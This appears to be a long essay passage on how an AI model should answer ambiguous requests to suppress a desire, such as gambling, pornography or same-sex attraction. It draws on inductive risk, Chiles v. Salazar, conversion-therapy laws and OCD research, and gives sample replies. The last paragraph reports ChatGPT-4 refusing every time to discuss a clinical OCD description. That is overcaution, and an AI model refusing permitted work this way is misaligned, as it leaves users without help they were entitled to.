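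Asking the question helps much less when the third response is available, because that response already has a cost of only 1. It still has the lowest cost after the answer "far longer", while reassurance has a slightly lower cost after the other answer, so asking reduces the average cost only from 1 to 0.9. A more revealing question, which separates the groups 90 to 10 instead of 80 to 20, would reduce it to 0.5.

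Asking also does harm, since some people who wanted help will close the app if they get a question instead. If one in ten leaves, and leaving does as much harm as a refusal, then the weaker question raises the average harm very slightly, to 1.01. The assistant can avoid most of this harm by giving some practical help first and putting the question at the end of the same message. People who leave will then have received some help, and the average harm is about 0.91.

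### Why the choice of threshold involves values

An assistant still needs values for S and R, however much it learns about a user's behaviour. This is an example of what philosophers of science call *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

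Some critics reply that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. An assistant can't avoid the decision so easily, because it has to give the user some answer. If it tells a man who is already ashamed that the odds of a compulsion are about even and lets him choose, he may hear only that he is probably ill.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) used research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that the consequences of error also matter at earlier stages, such as when researchers choose a method or characterize their data. They matter too when an assistant interprets a message. If a user writes "I slipped again" and the assistant takes this to mean a relapse, it has already favoured compulsion as the explanation before estimating any probability.

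Even if a developer never chooses values for S and R, the assistant's behavior implies some. An assistant that treats every request to stop as a sign of compulsion behaves as if S were almost zero. One that refuses when shame and compulsion are equally likely behaves as if S were at least as large as R.

### What makes the costs unequal

Severity is hard to summarize in one number, because either mistake will do little harm to most people and great harm to a few. Those few may account for much of S and R.

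Some harms are also easier to undo than others. A man who blocks a betting app unnecessarily can let the block expire, but a man can't get back wages he has lost, or years he spent avoiding every man he might have loved. So the harm from mistaken suppression depends heavily on what the assistant suggests.

The harm from refusing the gambler may begin within the hour, while the harm from suppression tends to build over months or years. Later harm is no less bad, but it leaves time for a friend or a doctor to step in. That is some reason to set S lower for an adult with supportive friends, but a poor one for a teenager who has told nobody else.

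Developers also see some mistakes more easily than others. A user notices a flat refusal immediately and can complain about it, but someone who was glad to get a suppression plan or false reassurance has no reason to complain at the time. A developer that judges harm by complaints will therefore probably overestimate the harm of flat refusal relative to the other two.

Either mistake is likely to do more harm to a man who has nobody else to talk to. If isolation doubled both costs in the worked example, to 12 and 8, the threshold would stay at 0.6, but a third response that still cost 1 would be best for any p between about 0.13 and 0.92. The case for a cautious middle course is therefore strongest for isolated people.

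Repetition across millions of chats doesn't move the threshold either, because it multiplies S and R equally, but it does make small improvements worth a lot of effort. If a million people a year sent the ambiguous message in the example, replacing refusal with the third response would prevent as much harm as 250,000 mistaken refusals cause. Copies of one assistant are also likely to make the same mistake with everyone who describes a problem in the same way, so asking again may not help, whereas asking a second human counsellor may, because counsellors make different mistakes.

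### Which mistake is worse

There is a good case that mistaken suppression is worse. The assistant adds a new harm, whereas a refusal leaves the person with the problem he already had, and many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. The gay man also gains little, because his attraction is unlikely to change.

On the other side, compulsions can kill people, and the person asking may be in danger that night. The distinction between harming and failing to help is also less clear than it seems, because an assistant that tells the gambler he has no problem has given him bad advice, and he may place another bet as a result. Suppressing a harmless desire often does little harm. Someone who bets five dollars a week without any trouble loses a hobby if he stops because an assistant mistook him for an addict.

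Neither argument settles the matter for every request, because the costs vary so much with the desire. The figures below are again illustrative.

| Request | S | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop being attracted to men | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Stop watching pornography | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Stop betting | 1 | 6 | 0.14 |

The threshold hardly matters for the first request, because an attraction isn't a repeated behaviour, so p is close to zero. For betting, the assistant should give practical help even if it thinks a compulsion is fairly unlikely. A third response with a cost of 1 would never be the best choice there, because its cost would have to be below about 0.86. An assistant that spent its reply wondering whether the gambler was only ashamed would waste his time. The choice is most difficult for the request about pornography.

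The same request can also have different costs for different people. If the gambler already sees a counsellor, R might fall from 6 to 1, which would raise the threshold to 0.5. If a fifteen-year-old boy asks how to stop looking at men because his father has threatened to throw him out, S is probably higher than for an adult who can leave home.

The kind of help matters at least as much. If a man says he is addicted to pornography, the assistant might suggest charging his phone outside the bedroom, or it might tell him that he is an addict. The suggestion does almost no harm if he has no compulsion, so S might be 0.5 and R might be 3, giving a threshold of 0.14. Calling him an addict could do a lot of harm if he isn't one, and adds little to the practical advice if he is, so S might be 6 and R might be 1, giving a threshold of 0.86. On a rough estimate, three in ten men who call themselves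 addicted have the disorder. That probability lies between the two thresholds, so the assistant should make the suggestion and leave out the label.

### Disagreement about the costs: Chiles v. Salazar

People can agree on p and the arithmetic and still disagree about S. *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the US Supreme Court decided on March 31, 2026, shows how deep that disagreement can be.

In 2019 Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change the sexual orientation or gender identity of anyone under 18, including by reducing same-sex attraction. Violators risked a fine, probation or the loss of their licence. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law. She said that some clients want to reduce or eliminate unwanted attractions, and that she wants to help them reach their own goals. The law allowed her to support a young client's exploration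 of his identity but not to help him change his orientation. In effect, Colorado had set S so high for these clients that no licensed counsellor could lawfully offer suppression, even to a client who sincerely asked for it.

The Court ruled eight to one for Chiles. It held that the law, as applied to her talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint, and it sent the case back to the lower courts, which should have examined the law more strictly. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which states can rarely do. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*, reads the opinion as a strong hint that the law will fail.

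Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, is mainly about whether a state may impose its own answer on counsellors. It doesn't find that conversion therapy is safe. Gorsuch pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association's 1952 manual listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. On Colorado's reasoning, he argued, a state could have forbidden counsellors at that time to affirm gay clients, and the courts would probably have upheld the ban. He worries that the loss table itself may be wrong. When a state writes one loss table into law, every licensed counsellor has to repeat any mistake in it.

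Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, gave much more weight to the harm. Conversion therapists, she wrote, tell young people that something about them needs fixing and then set them a goal they cannot reach. She regards talk therapy as medical treatment, for which states have long set standards, and such standards necessarily favour good care over bad. She warned that the ruling could leave states unable to discipline therapists who harm patients with words.

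Gorsuch's example shows that a professional consensus can be disastrously wrong, but not that the present one is. The evidence that change efforts rarely alter attraction includes measurements that nobody had made in 1952. Still, a judge in 1952 could have been as confident in the standards of that time as Jackson is in current ones. This history is a good reason for a developer to keep its estimates open to revision while still using the evidence there is now.

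Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but described a harder case that it had left open, in which a law restricts what counsellors say on a subject without favouring one side. She added that the opposite law, banning therapy that affirms a minor's orientation or identity, would fail for the same reason as Colorado's. Jackson replied that a standard of care cannot be neutral, because a state sets one only when it has a view about which treatments are safe or effective.

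The Court also did not decide whether Colorado's law survives strict scrutiny, and Chiles did not challenge the ban on physical methods such as electric shocks. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* objects that the majority gave no principle for deciding which standards of care remain enforceable and overlooked the child's own interests. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Doctors Can’t Be Made to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door* (2026) welcomes the ruling as a victory for patients as well as therapists.

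Ex-Gay Watch's *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) summarizes research by Monideepa Becerra and Glenn Turner, who found that 26 US jurisdictions banned conversion therapy by healthcare providers before the ruling. Colorado has since rewritten its definition to cover attempts to steer a minor towards any predetermined orientation or identity, which looks closer to the neutral law that Kagan described. In August a federal court reopened a therapist's challenge to Washington State's ban, according to Christianity Daily's *Washington Therapist’s Case Against Counseling Ban Reopened After Supreme Court Decision* (2026).

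The case concerns what states may forbid licensed counsellors to say, not what chatbots may say. Colorado conceded that life coaches and other unlicensed people could already give the advice Chiles wanted to give. The ruling also doesn't oblige a company to let its assistant offer such advice, because the First Amendment limits governments, not private firms. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argues that the decision rules out laws that bar AI systems from making certain recommendations, but it has an interest in that reading, and the Court did not decide the question.

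A developer still has to choose a reply for users who disagree about the costs, and can look for one that is acceptable on several estimates. In the worked example, at p = 0.5, someone who puts S at 6 would rather refuse than treat the case as a compulsion, while someone who puts S at 2 would rather treat it. The third response, which has a cost of 1, is best on the first estimate and tied for best on the second.

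The two may also disagree about that response. A pastor might think that an assistant that declines to call same-sex attraction a disorder has failed the man who asked for help. No calculation will change the pastor's mind, but evidence still bears on what the assistant should do. However much someone values a change in attraction, they have to multiply that value by the chance of it happening, which appears to be small.

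## Helping with self-control without calling the desire a disorder

In the worked example, the best answer to most ambiguous requests was practical help with the behaviour that didn't call the desire a disorder. As an actual message, this *default response* has seven parts:

1. Acknowledge the distress.
2. Ask what the behaviour costs the person, and what they want instead.
3. Offer self-control help that would do little harm if the desire turned out to be harmless.
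4. Say accurately what researchers know about the desire.
5. Leave open whether the person has an addiction or a disorder.
6. Name the signs that call for professional care.
7. Change course as the person says more.

### What the parts are for

The distress is real whether it comes from shame or compulsion, so an assistant can acknowledge it before it knows anything else. It can safely say "That sounds miserable," but "I can see why you'd want to be rid of this" implies to the gay man that his attraction is worth getting rid of.

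Asking a user how a desire harms him shows which harms would remain even if nobody disapproved. The gambler will probably mention money. The gay man may notice that every harm he lists is something other people would do to him if they knew. Asking a user what he wants instead shows whether he wants to change his behaviour or the desire itself. One question is usually enough in a first message, and it should come near the end.

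*Self-control help* is practical support for acting as one intends, such as planning, removing triggers, delaying and riding out urges. There is good evidence for planning. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that", and found a medium to large effect on whether people reached their goals. There is less evidence for riding out urges, but one small study is suggestive. Sarah Bowen and Alan Marlatt (2009) taught student smokers to watch an urge rise and fall without acting on it. Over the next week these students smoked less than a comparison group, although both groups reported similar urges. So people can sometimes change what they do without changing the desire.

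Self-control help is low-risk when the person can easily undo it and it doesn't cut him off from anyone, as with charging his phone in the kitchen. A plan to avoid every attractive man would cut him off from people. The gay man may have no behaviour to control, in which case the assistant should skip self-control help rather than invent something for him to resist. If he is spending half his pay on a dating app, the assistant can check whether it would give the same plan to a straight man with the same bills. It would suggest a spending limit to either man, but it wouldn't tell the straight man to stop looking at women, so it shouldn't tell the gay man to stop looking at men.

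Accurate information can disappoint people. An assistant can tell the gambler that urges usually pass and that many people with gambling problems recover, but it should tell the gay man that his attraction is unlikely to change. In a 2002 study, Ariel Shidlo and Michael Schroeder interviewed 202 people who had tried to change their orientation with a therapist or a group. Most had failed and many reported harm. A minority felt that the experience had helped them, though not necessarily with changing.

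The assistant can say that it cannot tell from a few messages whether someone has an addiction, and that they can block an app without settling the question. It should point to professional care if someone mentions suicide, shakes or sweats after stopping drinking, can't pay for food or rent, or is in danger from people at home. Professional care is also worth suggesting, though less urgently, if someone has made several serious attempts to stop and all of them failed.

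The assistant's first reply rests partly on a guess, which it must be willing to revise. If a man says he watches pornography twice a month and later explains that each time lasts a whole weekend, the assistant should start treating him as a heavy viewer. It may also need to lower its estimate of a problem's severity, as when a woman who reports a "shopping addiction" later explains that the problem is her husband's objection to her buying books.

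This kind of reply limits the damage from either mistake. If the assistant underestimates the gambler's problem, he still goes to bed with his accounts blocked. A man whose harmless habit it takes too seriously has only moved his phone charger, and hasn't been told he is ill. The drawbacks are that a severe gambler gets a milder message than a good counsellor would give him, and someone who wanted a plain yes or no about being an addict doesn't get one.

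### Three sample replies

The gambler has told the assistant about his lost wages, his savings and his promises to his wife. It might write:

> I'm glad you wrote before doing anything else tonight. First, are you safe? People sometimes think about suicide after a loss like this. If you're having those thoughts, I'd like you to call your emergency number or a crisis line now, and I'll help you find the number. If you're safe, we can make the next bet hard to place. If your banking app has a gambling block, you can turn it on now. If you tell me your country, I'll help you find its self-exclusion register, which bars you from licensed betting sites. If you feel like winning the money back, you could leave your phone in another room for twenty minutes. The urge will probably ease. You've lost your savings and tried to stop several times, so I hope you'll also talk to a gambling counsellor this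 week. You don't need to call yourself an addict to ring one. What happened the last time you stopped for a while?

The reply doesn't raise the possibility that he is only ashamed, because his lost savings show that shame isn't the whole problem. It also gives him something to do before it asks about his history.

The second user is the gay man, an adult, who has explained where his shame comes from and wants his attraction gone:

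> That sounds painful, and lonely too if you've had nobody to tell. I won't give you exercises for getting rid of your attraction to men. People who try rarely find that it changes, and some end up blaming themselves for failing. Being attracted to men isn't an illness. How you live is up to you, and your faith can be part of that. Some religious gay men date and marry, some choose celibacy, and some take years to decide. You don't have to work it out tonight. I can help with the self-hatred. We could look for people from your own tradition who have been through this, or a therapist who won't push you towards either answer. If anyone is threatening you, or you're thinking of hurting yourself, I'd like to know so we can deal with that first. Is there anyone in your life who would be kind about this if they knew?

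An assistant could easily spoil this reply by adding a tip for "when the thoughts come". The tip would contradict the first paragraph.

The third user is the occasional pornography viewer, who has called himself an addict and said how often he watches and why he feels guilty:

> It sounds as if you feel wretched for a long time afterwards. From what you've told me, I don't see the loss of control that clinicians look for, though I can't diagnose you. If your sleep, work or money is suffering, I'd want to know, because that would change my answer. You believe it's wrong, and I won't argue with that. If you'd like to watch less, it may help to notice when it usually happens. If it's late at night with your phone in bed, you could charge the phone in the kitchen. I wouldn't count days, because one slip would then feel like losing everything. Falling short of something you believe in isn't a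 disease. Is there someone in your faith you could talk to who wouldn't make you feel worse?

This reply comes closer to rejecting the label than the default response normally would. The man has supplied the figures, and if the assistant refused to draw any conclusion from them, he would be left with the frightening conclusion he started with.

### Clinical precedents

Therapists have worked with clients like the second man for decades, and some developed methods that don't decide the outcome in advance. For adults who want to change their orientation, the American Psychological Association task force recommended acceptance and support, a full assessment, active ways of coping, social support, and exploration of identity. The therapist begins without a goal for how the client should identify or live, and the treatment is the same whether he ends up accepting his attraction or rejecting it.

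In one set of interviews the task force reviewed, men said that being able to accept or "surrender" to their attractions reduced their fear and shame, whatever they ended up calling themselves. The task force based its advice on accounts like these and on clinical experience, because nobody had run controlled trials of the approach. An assistant can do parts of the approach in one conversation, such as questioning the idea that a man is worthless unless he is heterosexual, but exploring an identity takes much longer.

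More conservative authors have reached some of the same conclusions. Throckmorton and Yarhouse's *Sexual identity therapy* (2008) divides work with clients whose attractions conflict with their beliefs into four phases. First, the therapist asks why the client has come, and whether he is acting on his own beliefs or responding to pressure such as an ultimatum from his wife or church. Second, before the client agrees to any treatment, the therapist tells him that the major professional bodies don't consider same-sex attraction an illness, and explains how little good research exists. Third, the client has therapy if he still wants it, and fourth, he tries out a way of living that fits his values. In Throckmorton and Yarhouse's experience, some clients are satisfied after the second phase, which is encouraging for an assistant because it can provide honest information.

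An assistant shouldn't copy the whole framework. In the last phase, a client may limit contact with people and places connected with the identity he doesn't want. For a man who decides against a gay identity, that could mean losing the friends most likely to accept him. The framework also cites Robert Spitzer's 2003 study as evidence that efforts to change orientation have benefits, but Spitzer disowned the study in 2012. In *Sexual Identity Therapy is Not Reparative Therapy*, Throckmorton later stressed that he and Yarhouse offer no interventions to change orientation. Therapists still have little guidance, according to *First Do No Harm* (2021), which proposes a newer framework for the same clients.

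For the gambler, the closest model is *motivational interviewing*, which William Miller described in 1983 as a way of talking with problem drinkers and later developed with Stephen Rollnick. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects back what the client says and draws out the client's own reasons for changing. Miller and Rollnick warn counsellors against the "labelling trap" of arguing with a client about whether he is an alcoholic. He can cut down without agreeing that he is one.

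In 1993 Miller and two colleagues assigned 42 problem drinkers to a confrontational counselling style or a more sympathetic one. The more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later. Stubborn clients may provoke confrontation, so the therapists' behaviour may not have caused all of the extra drinking. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 119 studies, Brad Lundahl and colleagues found that motivational interviewing had an average benefit of 0.22 standard deviations, which is small but useful for such a short treatment.

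A counsellor using motivational interviewing normally steers the client towards an outcome. With a drinker, the counsellor wants him to drink less and pays more attention to whatever he says in favour of doing so. Used this way with the gay man, the technique would draw out his reasons for suppressing his attraction and make them more persuasive to him. Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors to stay neutral when it isn't their place to prefer one outcome, as when a client is deciding whether to have children. An assistant therefore needs to decide whether to steer before it uses the technique. It should steer the gambler away from betting but let the gay man decide how he will live.

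### AI tools that hold people to their intentions

There is some recent evidence that software built on language models can provide this kind of support. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that asks what someone means to do at their computer, asks up to two clarifying questions, and then watches the screen. When the person drifts away from the task, it shows a dismissible reminder. Twenty-two people tried it over three weeks, along with a simple reminder program and a version that only recorded their activity. They were off task about 10 percent of the time with the assistant and 17 percent with the simple reminders. They also rated their activity as slightly closer to what they had intended (4.44 against 4.23).

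A language model estimated how much time people spent off task, so the main result depends on the same kind of judgement that the tool makes. The participants were also trying to do ordinary work, and being distracted from an essay is very different from losing control of one's gambling.

The design may carry over better than the numbers. In interviews before the trial, most people who had used blocking software were dissatisfied with it. One had to switch off a blocker to study English on YouTube, and then wasted more time than before. People wanted polite reminders that left the choice to them. Such reminders suit the occasional pornography viewer, but the gambler needs a block he can't dismiss. A man who is ashamed of what he watches may also not want any program taking pictures of his screen.

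MindShift, a system built by Ruolan Wu and colleagues (2024), addressed something closer to problem behaviour. It used a language model to write messages for people who felt they used their phones too much, fitting each message to the person's mood and goals. In a five-week trial with 25 people, it cut phone use by 7 to 10 percent compared with a simpler version. Scores on a smartphone addiction questionnaire also fell.

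Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, explain why such small obstacles might work. People who are tempted may do things they would reject when calm, and a waiting period gives them time to calm down. The paper offers a way of thinking about design but no measurements. Its account fits the gambler well, since every morning he wants to stop, but not the gay man, whose attraction isn't an impulse that passes if he waits twenty minutes.

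### Davison's argument against offering to help

All this assumes that an assistant can help without endorsing the shame behind the request. Gerald Davison, an American psychologist, argued that a therapist can't. He had once worked on methods of sexual reorientation, and defended them by saying that he gave them only to people who asked. In *Análise do Comportamento e Terapia de Reorientação Sexual*, a history of the debate, Maio and Lopes (2024) describe how he changed his mind after attending a 1972 symposium run by Charles Silverstein, a gay psychologist. Silverstein said that guilt, shame and loneliness brought gay people to therapists, and that therapists should relieve these first and let clients choose afterwards.

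Davison presented his argument in a 1974 address as president of the Association for Advancement of Behavior Therapy, and published it in 1976. Davison (2020), in *The Ethics and Politics of Sexual Reorientation Therapy*, went over it again for a later audience. With a point he added in 1978, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Therapists are never neutral. A client works out what he wants while talking to someone he thinks is wise, and ends up wanting some of what the therapist believes he should want.
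2. Therapists largely decide what the problem is, because clients bring vague complaints and the therapist turns them into something to treat.
3. A cure implies a disease. A therapist who offers to change homosexuality condones the prejudice against it, even if he says that it is normal and even if the treatment fails.
4. Requests to change are not really voluntary, since they follow years of insults, sermons and talk of illness.
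5. Whether therapists *can* change someone's orientation is a separate question from whether they *ought* to.

He concluded that therapists should stop offering to change orientation, even to clients who ask. To show how odd the usual defence sounds, he made up a press release in which a governor bans discrimination against Protestants and, on the same day, funds research into converting them, explaining that the service is only for Protestants who want it.

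The argument applies fairly strongly to assistants. An assistant can write a suppression plan in seconds, and Davison thought that the mere availability of a technique encourages its use. A man who has told nobody else about his desire may also treat the reply as highly authoritative. If offering a cure implies that there is a disease, offering help with self-control implies that there is something to control, even if the assistant never uses the word "disorder".

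Davison's critics found several weak points in his argument, and Maio and Lopes summarize their replies. In 1978, E. T. Sturgis and H. E. Adams answered his third premise by pointing out that many people who go to behaviour therapists are healthy and just want to change something. This is true of a man who wants to spend less time on his phone, which is why the default response can be harmless. It is less convincing about attraction to men, because without the stigma there would seldom be a reason to treat the attraction.

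In reply to the fourth premise, they also argued that society puts pressure on anyone who departs from a norm, so homosexuality is not a special case. The gambler's wife has put pressure on him too, and nobody thinks an assistant should ignore him for that reason. Outside pressure can't be enough to disqualify a request, because it would rule out almost all requests. The two men differ because the gambler would still have good reason to stop if the pressure disappeared.

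Philip Feldman objected in 1977 that a therapist who refuses tells clients they can be happy only in ways the therapist approves of. The psychiatrist Seymour Halleck agreed with Davison that therapy is never neutral but wanted therapists to decide case by case. He expected most clients to change their minds once they understood their situation and their options.

Davison answered that therapists have no general duty to provide whatever a client requests, and that ending change programmes doesn't mean turning gay clients away. He argued that ending them would free therapists to work on the problems gay people have, instead of treating homosexuality as the problem. In the second sample reply, the assistant tries to do the same by refusing one technique and offering help with nearly everything else.

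The objection still partly applies to the third reply, because suggesting that a man charge his phone in the kitchen implies that watching less pornography would be better. But he gives up very little by trying it, and disapproval of pornography isn't always prejudice against a kind of person. An assistant that withheld the tip to avoid confirming his shame would be overriding a harmless choice.

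### The client's own religious commitments

Douglas Haldeman, an American psychologist and critic of conversion therapy, made the best-known case for respecting religious clients. He argued in 2002, in passages that Throckmorton and Yarhouse quote, that psychologists shouldn't discourage people who want to reconcile their orientation with their faith through conversion therapy. He included people who wanted to change their orientation, live in celibacy, or manage their attractions within a heterosexual marriage. Psychology can't tell anyone which religion to follow, and for some people leaving the church would be the greater loss, because their marriage, friendships and sense of purpose may depend on their faith.

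The task force took this seriously but argued that professionals who provide efforts to change sexual orientation simply because a client asks are giving up their responsibility to offer treatments that are likely to help and unlikely to harm. Respecting a client's religion doesn't require using a technique that doesn't work. The task force also noted that some writers treat faith as fixed and orientation as changeable, although many people change their religious affiliation during their lives.

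Celibacy is the hardest case. The task force advised therapists neither to promote nor to reject it, and to explore what draws the client to it and how he would cope with what he gives up. It found little research on how celibacy affects mental health. Some people find it fulfilling, while others become lonely and depressed. Studies suggest that only a minority of those who choose celibacy keep to it.

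Haldeman is more persuasive about goals than about methods. A gay man who has chosen celibacy after long thought doesn't need an assistant's approval, and the assistant shouldn't lecture him. It can help him find friends who share his faith, prepare for a difficult family visit or think about how to avoid growing old alone. But it has no good method for making him want men less, however sincere he is. He may reasonably complain that a vegetarian who misses meat would get more practical help with temptation than he does. The complaint has some merit, but unlike most vegetarians, he may have grown up hearing that his desire was a sickness.

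### Laws that cover suppression as well as change

In some places, the law would make no distinction between an assistant that promises to change the attraction and one that promises only to manage it. Canada's *Criminal Code* defines conversion therapy to include any practice, treatment or service designed to change a person's orientation to heterosexual or to "repress or reduce non-heterosexual attraction or sexual behaviour". Anyone who knowingly causes another person to undergo it can go to prison for up to five years. The definition exempts services for exploring one's identity, as long as they don't assume that one orientation is better than another.

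It is unclear whether a chat reply could meet the definition. According to Canadian Legal FAQs, a legal information site, the definition covers only formal or established interventions that are generally available to the public or some part of it. A single improvised answer probably doesn't qualify, but an app that sold a thirty-day course in reducing unwanted attractions might.

LawNow's *Canada follows other countries and bans conversion therapy* quotes an expert report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, which defines conversion therapy by the belief that orientation or gender identity "can and should be changed or suppressed". A bill before the Northern Ireland Assembly would cover attempts to change or suppress either one if the attempt causes the person harm, including distress. The Assembly's research paper for its members, *Conversion Practices (Criminalisation) Bill* (2026),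 notes that consent would not be a defence and that the bill includes "coaching or instruction", which is closer than therapy is to what a chatbot does. The bill would allow a defence of reasonableness.

On 25 June, the government published a draft bill to ban conversion practices in England and Wales, with penalties of up to five years in prison, according to DNA's *England and Wales move to ban conversion practices* (2026). Gendered Intelligence's *Conversion Practices Ban 101* points out that the bill has no exception for people who consent. The draft was still open for comment in early November.

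Legislators who write such definitions have largely agreed with Davison about consent, so telling the gay man how to control his urges could be a legal risk as well as bad advice. Their agreement doesn't show that suppression is harmful, however, and US courts may well reject similar limits on what counsellors say.

Read literally, the definitions also cover a plan to help the celibate man avoid sex with men, because the plan is designed to reduce non-heterosexual behaviour. Talking through his reasons looks much more like the exploration that Canada exempts. A spending limit on a dating app is probably safe too, because it is meant to save him money and would do the same for anyone.

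### When the word "addiction" helps

The opposite worry is that the default response avoids labels too readily. A gambler who is told he may not have an addiction could take that as permission to bet. A woman who has been sober for nine years and begins every meeting by saying she is an alcoholic could feel insulted if a chatbot avoided the word.

Programmes that use the label can work well. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous usually introduce themselves as alcoholics, although the only requirement for membership is a desire to stop drinking. In a 2020 Cochrane review, John Kelly, Keith Humphreys and Marica Ferri examined 27 studies of the fellowship and of treatments that encourage people to join it. About 42 percent of participants were completely abstinent a year after structured programmes of this kind, compared with 35 percent after other treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy.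 Nobody can say how much the label contributed, because members also get friends, a sponsor and somewhere to go in the evening.

Other evidence suggests that the exact identity matters. Sarah Buckingham and colleagues (2013) found that members of such groups who saw themselves more as "recovering addicts" than as "addicts" were more confident that they could stay off drugs or alcohol. The confidence may have come first, since people who are doing well will find it easier to feel that they are recovering. Many people also get better without a recovery identity. In a national survey by Kelly and colleagues (2018), about 45 percent of American adults who had overcome an alcohol or drug problem described themselves as in recovery, and about 40 percent had never done so.

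The label can also do harm. Miller and colleagues (1996) followed 122 people after they sought treatment for alcohol problems, and found that those who believed more strongly that alcoholism is a disease were more likely to relapse within six months. People with worse problems may be more likely to believe this, so the belief may not have caused the relapses. Among people who haven't yet sought help, those who are sure they aren't alcoholics can use the label to conclude that they are fine. An experiment by James Morris and colleagues (2020) is better evidence about this group. Harmful drinkers with no experience of addiction were more willing to recognise a problem after reading that drinking problems lie on a continuum than after reading that people either are or aren't alcoholics.

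Labels affect professionals too. In 2010 John Kelly and Cassandra Westerhoff gave more than 500 clinicians a description of a patient, calling him either a "substance abuser" or someone with a "substance use disorder". Those who read "abuser" were somewhat more likely to think he was to blame and deserved punishment.

None of these studies tested what happens when an assistant uses or avoids the word. The most sensible practice is probably to use it with people whose recovery already relies on it, and not to be the first to apply it to anyone else. The assistant can call the sober woman an alcoholic in recovery because she does, and help her find a meeting while she is travelling. With the gambler, it can leave the diagnosis to a clinician, who may need one to arrange treatment or insurance, and still be blunt about the betting: "Whatever you call it, you've lost your savings and you need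 to stop." The man who watches pornography twice a month uses the same word as the sober woman, but so far only to condemn himself, without the sponsor and nine years of practice that accompany it for her.

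## Conditions that self-control help makes worse

For people with certain conditions, removing triggers, setting rules and riding out urges can make the problem worse, and these people may be the ones who ask for such help most urgently. This weakens the case for the default response, which rests on how little harm it does when an assistant has misjudged someone.

### Obsessive fears about being gay or sinful

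Suppose a man writes, "I keep thinking I might be gay and I need it to stop." He may be gay and ashamed, or he may be straight and have obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have *obsessions*, which are recurring, unwanted thoughts, images or urges, and *compulsions*, which in this narrower clinical sense are things they do to relieve the distress. *Treating Sexual Orientation Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder with Cognitive Analytic Therapy* (Osivwemu, Simmonds-Buckley and colleagues, 2025) describes a heterosexual man of 28 who had obsessions about his sexual identity and responded with avoidance and requests for reassurance.

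Sexual obsessions are fairly common in OCD. The review *Sexuality and Related Disorders in OCD and Their Symptoms* lists samples in which about 2 to 60 percent of patients had them. The range is wide partly because researchers group obsessions differently. Religious obsessions, or *scrupulosity*, follow the same pattern. A woman may fear that a stray thought during prayer was blasphemy, and repeat the prayer until it feels right.

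Helping either of them push the thought away is a bad idea, because suppression doesn't appear to work in people with OCD. If the man also avoids the gym and his male friends, he never learns that he could have coped with the doubt.

Reassurance is a more tempting mistake, because it sounds kind and is close to what the ashamed gay man needs. "You've only ever been attracted to women, so you're probably straight" may calm the man with OCD for ten minutes, until he thinks of an exception and asks again. Telling him that it's fine to be gay doesn't help much either, since he may already believe that. He wants to be certain whether he is gay or straight, and nobody can make him certain enough.

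The best-supported psychological treatment is *exposure and response prevention*, in which the patient deliberately faces what sets off the obsession and refrains from the compulsion. The man might read a coming-out story without checking his body for arousal or asking his girlfriend what she thinks. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain the current theory of why this works. The patient predicts a catastrophe and stays with the uncertainty long enough to see that it doesn't come. He forms a new association that competes with the old one between the thought and danger but doesn't erase it. Reassurance ends the uncertainty too early, so he learns less. The treatment isn't a conversion practice, because the therapist isn't trying to reduce anyone's attraction to men.

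A chatbot may be especially bad for this man because it is such a good source of reassurance. Relatives get tired of the question, but he can ask a chatbot at any hour and regenerate the answer until it fits his particular doubt. Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that exposure depends on, but there is some evidence that people use AI in this way. For *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) read 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for people with OCD, and 31 described compulsions such as seeking reassurance, confessing or having the chatbot make decisions. One poster had started taking the questions to ChatGPT, so friends thought the poster was getting better. Another found that ChatGPT had stopped answering the reassurance questions. Barkhuff chose the posts by keyword search and coded them alone, so the numbers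 can't be used to estimate how common any of this is.

### How often professionals miss it

An assistant can't fairly be expected to recognize these cases easily, because professionals often don't. For *High rates of OCD symptom misidentification by mental health professionals* (2013), Kimberly Glazier and her colleagues sent American psychologists short descriptions of people with OCD. Of the 360 who replied, 38.9 percent gave another diagnosis. The error rate was 15.8 percent when the obsession was about contamination, 28.8 percent when it was religious and 77.0 percent when it was about being gay.

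Glazier's team later tried the exercise on 208 primary care physicians in the New York area. About half missed the OCD, and 85 percent missed it in the description of a man with obsessions about homosexuality. Their most common wrong answer for him was confusion about his sexual identity. Of the physicians who missed the OCD, 47 percent recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, compared with 66 percent of those who recognised it. The exact percentages are uncertain because only 26 physicians saw the description about homosexuality and most of the people approached in either survey didn't respond, but the difference in error rates between the contamination and homosexuality descriptions is too large to be due to chance.

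Language models do much better on the same descriptions. Kim, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models outperform mental and medical health care professionals*, gave them to three chatbots, which put OCD first in 49 of 51 answers. In one of the two errors, a model failed to distinguish obsessions about orientation from confusion about sexual identity. ChatGPT-4 refused every time to discuss a man with obsessions about children because the description broke its content rules, so it would have wrongly refused a real user with that fear.

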